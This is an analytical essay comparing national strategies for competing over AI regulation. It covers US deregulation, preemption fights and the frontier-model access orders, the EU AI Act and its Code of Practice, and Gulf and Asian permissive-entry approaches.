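# How Countries Compete over AI Regulation: Light-Touch, Rights-Protective and Permissive-Entry Strategies Compared

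## What it means for jurisdictions to compete over AI rules

Regulatory competition means that governments set rules partly to attract firms and capital, or to make their rules prevail over those of others. The competitors are jurisdictions, territories that can make and enforce their own laws, so they include California and the European Union as well as countries such as France and Japan. Company law is the classic example, and artificial intelligence is a recent one. Smuha (2021), in *From a ‘Race to AI’ to a ‘Race to AI Regulation’*, described how countries already racing to build AI had begun to compete over how to regulate it. Smuha also pointed out that regulation can help an industry by giving firms legal certainty and speeding the uptake of the technology.

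By late 2026, three broad strategies stood out. The United States puts few binding duties on AI developers at the national level. The European Union requires companies to meet a long list of duties to sell in its market. The Gulf states, Singapore and Japan invite foreign AI firms in and ask comparatively little of them. People disagree about what governments gain from each strategy, partly because they use the same few words for different things.

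### Frontier models and how laws define them

Most of the rivalry concerns a small number of systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, so the label passes from older models to newer ones every few months. A law needs something steadier. As Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains, the most common legal test is compute, which here means the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train the model. (On an abacus, it would be roughly the number of times the beads move.)

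The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, including any later fine-tuning. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore exceeds only the European threshold.

Both numbers are proxies for capability, and they are becoming less accurate. In December 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, released figures on how its models have improved. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, discusses a different measure, a score for how well a model compresses text before its later training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relayed a remark that most of the company's frontier models had used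 no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used considerably less. A reply to that post noted that the strongest Claude models may still have used more. Even so, a model can advance the frontier and fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. This matters for competition between jurisdictions because the threshold determines which companies bear the duties they are competing over.

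### What can move, and what makes it move

An AI company has at least five parts that respond to different rules, though people often speak of AI "moving" to friendlier places as if a company were a single unit.

A headquarters, in the legal sense, is an address and a choice of company law, so a firm can change it without moving any engineers. *Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein, 2000) argues that American corporations choose where to incorporate separately from where to operate, and that the second choice depends on factors such as labour, taxes and closeness to markets. Research staff are harder to move. They have families and visas, and immigration law and the presence of other employers matter more to them than any duty to file a safety report. Data centres need electricity, land, building permits and chips, and the chips may need an export licence from another country's government. Once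 built, a data centre stays where it is, though the models it runs can serve people on other continents.

Product launches are the quickest to move. A company can release a model in one market and withhold it from another on the same day. AI rules affect these decisions directly because they govern what the company may offer to people in each market. Users hardly move at all, so a government with many prosperous users controls access to a market that companies want and cannot relocate.

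The design of a law matters as much as its strictness. Suppose a law applies to anyone who offers a model to Europeans. A firm gains nothing under that law by moving its headquarters from Paris to Dubai, since the same duties apply as long as it sells in Europe. It can only comply, evade the law or stay out of the market. If a law applies instead to training that takes place on a country's soil, the firm can escape it by training abroad. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm arranges its location, structure or product so that weaker rules apply. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, compares it to merchants who dodged a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, and warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to places with fewer restrictions. The warning is plausible for laws that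 depend on where a model is trained, but much less so for laws that depend on where it is offered.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the choices governments and companies face as a game played in turns. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company decides whether to comply or evade. If a company evades, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad. The company may then leave the market altogether, as Google and Meta did in China rather than comply with its censorship laws. A milder version has appeared in Europe, where Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models, citing legal uncertainty. The outcome depends on what each side stands to lose at each step, and a company's threat to leave puts more pressure on the government of a small market than on that of a large one.

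### Three older theories

Economists and lawyers were arguing about competition between governments long before anyone regulated AI, and their arguments supply most of the vocabulary.

The hopeful view goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout. A rational voter will understate how much he wants public goods such as parks and policing, hoping to enjoy them while others pay the tax, so no market reveals the true demand. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) argued that something like a market does exist for local goods. Towns offer different bundles of taxes and services, and people move to the one that suits them. Parents pick a town with good schools, and golfers pick one with a municipal course. By moving or staying put, people reveal their demand for local public goods, as shoppers do when they buy things.

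Tiebout's model, which he acknowledged was extreme, assumes that residents can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and need not worry about finding a job. It also assumes that one town's services neither help nor harm other towns. By this reasoning, variety in AI rules would be healthy because each society could have its preferred balance of risk and speed. But the assumption about neighbours fails badly for frontier AI. If an AI model developed under one country's lax rules helps someone attack computers in another, the victims never chose those rules and cannot escape them by moving. Also, the parties choosing between jurisdictions are mostly companies, whereas in Tiebout's model the people who move are the ones who live with the result.

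A more pessimistic view of this competition came from a dispute over Delaware. An American company can incorporate in any state and do business in all of them. In 1974 the law professor William Cary observed that Delaware had chartered 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange, and that about a quarter of the state's revenue came from corporation services. In Loewenstein's account, Cary argued that because managers decide where to incorporate, a state that wants the fees will write law that favors managers at the expense of shareholders. If another state offers more attractive terms, Delaware will match them. Cary called this a race to the bottom, in which jurisdictions weaken their rules in turn because each fears losing business to the others. He proposed a federal minimum that no state could undercut.

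Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that competition between states improves company law. He argued that investors can see which law governs a company. If that law lets managers cheat them, they will pay less for the shares, and raising money will cost the company more than it costs its rivals. Its profits and share price will fall until an outsider buys it cheaply, moves it to a state with better law and replaces the managers. Managers who foresee this will choose a state with good law from the start.

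Loewenstein doubted both men. After twenty-five years, Delaware's law had not steadily shifted in managers' favour, and most other states were barely competing for charters. Few had tried to copy Delaware's fast, specialised business court, which was a good reason to incorporate there regardless of its statute. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argued that the real pressure on Delaware comes from Washington, because the federal government takes over big questions or threatens to, and Delaware's lawmakers know it.

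Winter's optimism depends on the people at risk being able to punish a bad choice of law. Lax company law hurts investors, who can respond by raising a company's cost of capital. The people whom AI rules protect are often bystanders, such as a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects or a hospital that loses its computers to an attack, and they do not set Anthropic's or Google's cost of capital. Unless courts, insurers or customers pass the harm back to the developer, the check Winter relied on is missing. Cary could still be wrong, because governments may not compete as hard as he supposed.

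The third theory, which the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect, explains how strict rules can spread. Ma and Woods (2022), of the American broadcaster NPR, give Vogel's main example, California's regulation of car emissions, which goes back to the 1970s. Vogel and Kagan (2002) explain in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* that a carmaker that wants to sell in a large, strict market must build cleaner cars for it, and would then rather make one kind of car than two. It may also lobby for the strict standard at home, where rivals that have not yet adapted will struggle. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders* presents some statistical evidence consistent with this kind of "trading up" among developing countries that export cars and parts to countries with stricter emission standards.

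Vogel and Kagan identify four conditions in the research they review that make the effect likely. The rule should concern the product itself, not how it is made. The strict market should be large relative to the other country's. Adapting should cost little compared with the value of access. And the country's main export market should have markedly stricter rules than its own. The first condition matters a great deal because steel from a dirty furnace looks the same as steel from a clean one, so a buyer country's pollution limits give a foreign steelmaker no reason to change. Still, rules about production sometimes do change foreign practice. When the European Community banned fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps, Canada and, to a lesser degree, the United States adjusted. But when it banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, the United States refused to adjust because changing its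 farming would have cost far more.

Some AI rules concern the product, such as a duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Others concern production, such as a duty to guard a model against theft during training, and nothing in the finished chatbot shows whether the company met that duty. Vogel and Kagan also relay a caution from the political scientist Miles Kahler, omitted from more hopeful accounts, that large markets do not always prefer strict rules. In finance and telecommunications, rich countries such as the United States may prefer looser standards and export those. Because the California effect depends on market size, it could spread permissive AI rules abroad as well as protective ones.

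### Two kinds of influence

Governments that compete over AI rules usually say they want influence or leadership, which can mean two different things. Technological influence means having the models, firms, talent or infrastructure that others depend on. Governance influence means changing the rules in other places, or how firms and governments there behave. Technological influence can help a government gain governance influence, but neither guarantees the other.

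The EU's rules on phone chargers show that a jurisdiction can have governance influence without technological influence. The EU has no phone maker to match Apple, yet when it required a common charging socket, Apple adopted that socket worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues cite this as a recent case of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad, but they are much less sure that the AI Act will spread in the same way.

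The United States is the opposite case on safety duties for AI. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a European research centre on regulation, finds that frontier models appear to be concentrated in a few firms, most of them American. Much of the world therefore depends on American AI. Yet Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026, according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), an overview by the news agency AFP, so foreign parliaments have no US national statute on frontier models to copy. The United States does influence AI governance abroad through export controls, its power to forbid or license the transfer of technology to foreigners, which it uses to shape what others can do with AI chips.

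### The three strategies side by side

The table gives each strategy in its plain form. In the European row, "general-purpose AI model" is the AI Act's term for a model that can do many tasks and be built into many products.

| Strategy | What the government asks of a frontier developer | What it offers | What it hopes to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch policy (United States) | Voluntary steps, such as early government access to new models and independent audits; compliance with existing law | Freedom to build and release quickly, and a federal push to block state AI laws | Faster development at home and a lead over China |
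| Rights-protective regulation (European Union) | Binding duties on transparency, copyright and safety for general-purpose AI models; no use of AI for prohibited practices | Access to a large market, with one main AI law for all member states | Protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and a say in rules elsewhere |
| Permissive entry (Gulf states, Singapore, Japan) | Few AI-specific duties, often in the form of guidance | Capital, energy, land or fast permits, in a mix that varies by country | Data centres, skills and access to models that local firms do not build |

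These labels describe tendencies, and every government in the table departs from its own label. CERRE finds broadly the same aims behind AI policy in every jurisdiction it studied, including preventing harm, protecting rights, promoting innovation and guarding national security. Jurisdictions differ in which aim they prioritize when two conflict, and that can change after an election or a scare.

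The light-touch label fits the US federal government better than the country as a whole. California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and the National Law Review notes that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. The federal government has also become less hands-off. After companies released models in 2026 that could carry out serious cyberattacks, President Trump issued an order in June that invites but does not require developers to let the government see their strongest models up to 30 days early, eNCA reports. In September the heads of the major AI companies signed a White House accord on audits and board-level oversight, but it carries no penalties. CERRE argues that federal policy has moved from a market-driven approach towards state influence over the whole AI industry,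 in the name of beating China.

Europe has moved slightly toward lighter regulation. European companies feared that the AI Act would hold them back against American and Chinese rivals, and they won a delay to its rules on high-risk systems, meaning AI used in regulated products or for listed sensitive purposes such as hiring. The permissive-entry countries have less in common than the countries in the other two groups. CERRE places Japan and Singapore with Britain and Canada among the "middle powers", which face powerful, largely foreign AI companies and prefer soft law (guidance without legal force) and international agreement. A Gulf state with money and energy to offer has a different bargaining position, even if a foreign company finds its rules similarly light.

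China fits none of the three strategies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the American regime market-driven, the European one rights-oriented and the Chinese one state-led, and the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* takes her scheme as its starting point. China has many binding AI rules, but they serve censorship and state direction of industry as well as user protection. CERRE describes China's private firms as effectively subordinate to the state's objectives.

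## The case for light-touch rules: the United States

The American argument for light-touch rules is mostly about China. Its supporters believe that the two countries are racing to build the most capable AI, that the winner's technology will spread around the world, and that rules on American developers help China. The Trump administration acted on these beliefs in 2025. In 2026, after new models proved good at hacking, it began to intervene in the release of individual models, and critics on both left and right started to call these interventions licensing.

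### From repeal to the Action Plan

In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later Trump signed an order that called for the country to keep its dominance in AI and for a plan to do so.

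The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, then lists more than 90 measures. Many of them would remove rules, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The White House would ask businesses which federal regulations hold AI back, and agencies would then revise or repeal them. Officials would review every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency, had opened under Biden to check whether its legal theory burdened AI innovation. Agencies that fund AI would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before awarding money.

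The plan takes a light touch with AI developers, but much of it proposes government action unrelated to deregulation. It calls for a bigger power grid, more research into why models behave as they do, tighter enforcement of chip export controls, and government tests of frontier models for cyber and weapons risks. Any institution that takes federal science money would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers.

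### Washington against the states

Congress had passed no general AI law, so state legislatures wrote their own. The University of Turku counted nearly 40 states that pursued AI legislation in 2025. The administration wanted preemption, a national law that overrides state laws, and has sought it ever since.

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Republicans put into their 2025 tax and spending bill. CIO Dive, a trade publication, described a Senate version that would deny a share of a $500 million broadband fund to any state that enforced AI rules during the ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. By November Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

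Trump then went around Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot by itself cancel a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and federal funding. Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a review naming "onerous" state laws. A state with a law on that list would lose some of its remaining broadband money, and agencies would consider limiting other grants to states that promised not to enforce such laws while receiving the money. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, to consider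 a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards.

The order gives three reasons. Fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. Some state laws regulate activity outside the state. And some, in Trump's view, force ideology into models. The order's example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it says might push a model to give false answers so that no protected group fares worse.

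The concern about start-ups is serious for a small company selling, say, a hiring tool in thirty states. It is much weaker for frontier models, since California's heaviest duties fall only on large developers. The argument about state laws reaching across borders can also be used against the administration. If one state's law changes how companies behave everywhere, as California's car rules did, companies are in practice following one rule. That is roughly what the administration says it wants, but it objects to California writing the rule.

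The December order also gave the states less leeway than the Action Plan had. In July the administration had said that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. In December Trump promised only that the national law he wanted would leave certain topics to the states, including child safety, most rules on data centres and the states' own purchases of AI. The University of Turku notes that Senator Ed Markey responded to the order with a bill to protect the states' right to regulate AI.

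In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its proposal, the National Policy Framework. According to the University of Turku's analysis, states would keep their powers over consumer protection and procurement but could no longer regulate how companies develop models or hold a developer liable when someone else misuses one. The White House also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. Democrats raised concerns about accountability, with some reason, since the proposal would remove state duties on developers and put little in their place.

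A compromise House bill appeared in June, drafted by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also write some existing federal AI programmes into law, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Congress did not pass it. In September, some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. In October, eNCA reported that Congress had repeatedly refused to override the states and that state laws were taking effect.

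The "minimally burdensome" national standard was therefore still only a request. The threat of one may still have had some effect, because a state legislator who could lose broadband money has a reason to be cautious. Roe thought the threat of federal action had a similar effect in Delaware.

### How speed is supposed to become influence

David Sacks, a technology investor who became the White House "czar" for AI and crypto, gave one of the fullest spoken versions of the argument at an Amazon conference in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* summarizes his plan, which is to out-innovate China, then build the most infrastructure, then build the largest ecosystem. The Action Plan adds that the country with the largest ecosystem then sets the standards.

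The case for light-touch rules begins with speed. Supporters argue that private companies do most of the innovating in America, so the government should stay out of their way. "We gotta let the private sector cook," as Sacks put it. On this view, rules can stop a company from causing harm but cannot improve its models, and a country that concentrates on rules will fall behind one that concentrates on models. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that good standards emerge as practitioners try things and fix what breaks. It warns that a licensing regime would lock in current standards and protect the companies that can already afford to meet them, so good new ideas may never reach the market.

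Sacks also wanted the United States to have far more compute than China, and said the obstacles were "permitting and power generation". He said the American grid had barely grown in a decade, while China had doubled its own. He may well be right, but permitting rules are separate from rules on AI models. A government could approve power stations in a month and still require safety tests for frontier models. Evidence that slow permits hold back data centres is therefore little help in predicting the effects of a duty to report safety tests.

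The strategy also depends on the rest of the world using what America builds. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that the race is about the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share". Sacks said that America would be winning if its technology made up 80 percent of global compute in five years, and losing if the Chinese company Huawei had that share. This is why he also opposed Biden's limits on chip exports to much of the world, and why the administration wants to sell allies complete packages of American AI.

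The last step in the argument is that having more users brings more influence. The Action Plan states that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." This is plausible because developers learn the tools that everyone else uses, write software that fits them, and then find it hard to switch. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may spread these habits fastest, and the plan suggests that they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, compares them to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

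But "standards" can mean technical conventions or legal rules. An American chip or model brings American technical conventions with it, and perhaps American assumptions about what a chatbot should refuse to discuss, but not American law. Europeans use ChatGPT in great numbers under European rules, and in August 2026 the EU put it on its list of digital services subject to closer legal scrutiny. Market share gives the United States technological influence, but influence over governance would take something more, such as the diplomatic effort that the Action Plan also calls for, in which American officials would argue against "burdensome regulations" at the United Nations, the OECD and the G7.

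### What the companies want

Sacks warns about foreign customers choosing Chinese products, not about AI companies leaving the country. The companies' requests also go beyond lighter rules. When the Action Plan came out, Amazon praised the effort to establish "consistent standards" at state and federal level, in a comment the White House collected in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). A single strict rule would also provide that consistency.

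Anthropic went further in June 2026, proposing that the government have standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) recounts. Sacks calls such proposals attempts at "regulatory capture", in which established firms seek rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. That can happen, but his objection is about motive, and a rule that benefits Anthropic can still be a good one.

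Sacks's best evidence came on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see), and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. Sacks, who had given up the title of czar but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". He complained in particular about bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release.

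This argument has merit. No American regulator can recall a Chinese model once people have downloaded it, so a rule that binds only American developers provides less safety than it seems to, while those developers carry the whole burden. But Kimi K3 does not fit well with Sacks's case against regulation. The first federal interventions in American releases began only about five weeks before its release, too late to explain how Moonshot caught up. Moonshot did most of its catching up while federal policy was as light as Sacks could have wished, and it works in a country with many binding AI rules.

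### The June order

The policy began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Officials drafted an order that would let the government examine such models early, and the White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. It cancelled the event hours before the ceremony, after phone calls from Sacks and others, according to a report in Lawfare, a national security law publication. The loudest objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Trump said that day that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

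Twelve days later he signed a version that cut the government's access window from 90 days to 30. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, described the text as otherwise almost the same as the leaked draft and called the order a significant loss for Sacks's side.

Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's code-breaking and cyber-intelligence service, uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The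 government and the developer choose those partners together. The 30-day limit covers only the period before this limited release, so the general public may wait longer. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

Sacks worries about delay, and in June 2025 he estimated that China was perhaps three to six months behind. A ninety-day wait would equal between half and all of that lead, and a thirty-day wait between a sixth and a third. But the delay does not accumulate. If every model comes out a month late, the tenth is no later than the first. The order also does not bar a company from using a new model internally during the wait, so research on the next one can continue. The company loses sales and users get the model later, which is a real harm but a smaller one than talk of losing a race implies.

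### Voluntary, in a manner of speaking

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this "Bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked it to wait. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". News came on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

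*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that none of these steps creates a licence by itself, but together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. OpenAI complied voluntarily, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's products off the market. The administration then finished its framework for early access in August and declined to publish it. Conner's follow-up in Lawfare that October, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), lists what is still unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether a company that takes part may share its model with other governments.

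Conner is a critic of Trump, but people with quite different politics had reached the same diagnosis earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-innovation think tank, on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. The James Madison Institute, which favours limited government, had warned in May that pre-vetting would change the balance of power, because a company that cannot earn money from a model until officials clear it will make concessions to get it cleared, and the next official may want concessions about speech. Conner similarly fears that an administration could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a model before an election and leave out the other.

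The critics disagree about the remedy. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. AEI wants to end the vetting. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies win in foreign markets.

The administration answers that the framework is voluntary. Officials contrast it with what they call Biden's top-down approach and say that Trump works "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The order's text supports them. Just Security, a national security law site, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit without a statute, and the order invokes none. In July, the nonpartisan Congressional Research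 Service read the order as broadly continuing the federal government's reliance on voluntary testing. It was also concerned that major developers might decline to take part, leaving gaps.

The administration is right about the law, but companies may not feel free to refuse. The only convincing test would be for a company to decline, release a covered model anyway and suffer no consequences. That would be risky, because the export-control action showed that the government had a separate legal tool it could use. While the framework stays secret, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had tried.

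The secrecy also deprives companies of the legal certainty that a formal licence would give them, which Smuha identifies as a way regulation can help an industry. A published licensing law has criteria, deadlines and appeals, whereas OpenAI had only a request and a wait of unknown length. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, describing an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models get approval. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly complains that the White House opposes AI regulation while shaping the industry case by case.

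### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company commits to set up robust internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check whether they work, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The text leaves room for later legislation, saying that it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee the whole enterprise.

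Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. These terms are much closer to the original policy than the events of June were. Under the accord, no official approves a release, and a company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty. If an auditor finds that a company's controls have failed, the finding goes to the company's own board, which answers to shareholders rather than the public. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the accord and told reporters the same day that discussions were continuing on how to address the technology's "very real risks".

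For nearly every AI developer in America, federal policy in late 2026 was still light. A start-up with a medical chatbot, for example, had no reason to consider the National Security Agency. The few companies whose models might be dangerous if hackers used them also had light written duties, but the government had shown that it could stop a release, and nobody outside the government could say when it would do so again.

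### Did light rules produce the American lead?

Trump's June order opens by crediting the country's lead in AI to its talent and innovation, and to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Talent's role is hard to dispute, but the dates cast doubt on the claim that light regulation helped produce the lead.

In July 2025, six months after Trump returned to office, the Action Plan described the United States as already the global leader in data centre construction, computing hardware and models. Companies need years to design chips, build data centres and assemble research teams, so most of this work must have started before his return, and some of it happened while Biden's reporting rule was in force. The lead therefore cannot by itself show that Trump's policy works, and at most shows that Biden's rule had not destroyed it.

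The trend since then is no better as evidence of whether the policy works. In June 2025 Sacks put the gap at three to six months, much smaller than people had recently imagined. In July 2026 he was alarmed that a Chinese model had come first on a coding leaderboard and was scoring at or near the frontier elsewhere. This suggests a shrinking lead, but it would be unfair to count that against the policy, because the lead might have shrunk faster under stricter rules. The same uncertainty applies when the administration takes credit for the lead.

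Supporters can make a better argument by attributing America's lead to decades of restraint, of which 2025 was only the latest part. Sacks wrote that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet", and Conner points out that even Biden's order put just two main kinds of regulation on AI and cloud companies. This explanation fits the dates much better, but it weakens the case for the recent measures. A lead that grew over decades of light rules and survived one modest reporting duty does not obviously depend on abolishing that duty or suing Colorado.

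Good evidence for the American argument would come from a comparison in which the rules differ and little else does. AEI suggests one when it says that European regulation has delayed product launches and discouraged investment. The claim about launches is more useful, because the same company often offers the same product on both sides of the Atlantic, with the same engineers and funding. A late European launch can show that rules affect when people get a product, but not that rules decide where companies build it, which the American argument also depends on.

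## The case for rights-protective law: the European Union

The European argument for regulating AI starts with the people AI affects, such as a job applicant rejected by a program. Its supporters believe these people have rights that companies may not sacrifice for speed, and that Europe's market is rich enough to make companies respect those rights. The AI Act puts this view into law. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems less than a week before they were due to apply. A few days later, it gained the power to fine developers of frontier models.

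### How the AI Act works

The Act regulates most AI according to its use. A spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants may work similarly, but a mistake by the ranking program can keep someone from getting a job. The Act therefore places many duties on the maker of the ranking program and almost none on the maker of the spam filter.

A few uses are illegal. Companies may not offer AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions or exploits weaknesses such as old age or disability. Nobody may score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or build a face-recognition database by scraping photographs from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The police may use live face recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person.

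Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, one on AI that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Many image generators could produce both, so lawmakers had to decide when to hold the maker responsible. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not sell a system that it intends to produce such material. It also may not sell a system without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it.

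High-risk systems are legal if they meet certain conditions. Some are used in sensitive areas that the Act lists, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Others perform a safety function in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. Before selling a CV-screening tool, a company would have to check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, make the tool keep logs, and design it so that a person can overrule it. The company would then check the tool against the Act's requirements, usually without an outside inspector. Public bodies, and some private users such as banks that assess people's credit, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system.

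Transparency duties cover many more products and are less demanding. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has had to label it. AI-generated content must also carry a mark that other software can detect. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the example of a shop that may use cameras to read customers' emotions and target advertisements at them, but must put up a sign.

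General-purpose models need separate rules because their developers cannot foresee every use. One customer may use a model to write poems and another to screen CVs. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model for regulators and for the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

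Developers have extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, because the Act presumes that such models pose "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm. They must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The risks include loss of human control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can extend the duties to a model below it that is unusually capable or widely used. This flexibility helps as compute becomes a poorer measure of capability, but it leaves developers near the threshold less sure of their duties.

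### What the Code of Practice asks

The Act contains little detail on how a developer should assess systemic risk. That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and most of the big American developers have signed at least part of it.

Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models. A developer fills in a standard form describing the model, how it was trained and where the data came from. The developer also agrees not to bypass paywalls when collecting data, and to obey the machine-readable notices that website owners use to refuse access to crawlers.

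The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer first writes a framework that sets out how much risk it will accept. For each model, it lists the ways the model could cause large-scale harm, runs tests, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. It sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and in most cases it must bring in outside evaluators. After a serious incident, it must file a first report, within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

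Each developer chooses the level of risk it will accept, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different decisions and both follow the Code. The AI Office can question their reasoning, but it relies heavily on what they tell it. In an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

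A company that signs the Code can use it to show how it complies with the Act, but signing does not prove compliance. The 2026 regulation describes the Code's legal effect as "limited". In particular, the Code gives no "presumption of conformity", the legal assumption of compliance that companies get when they follow an official EU technical standard.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

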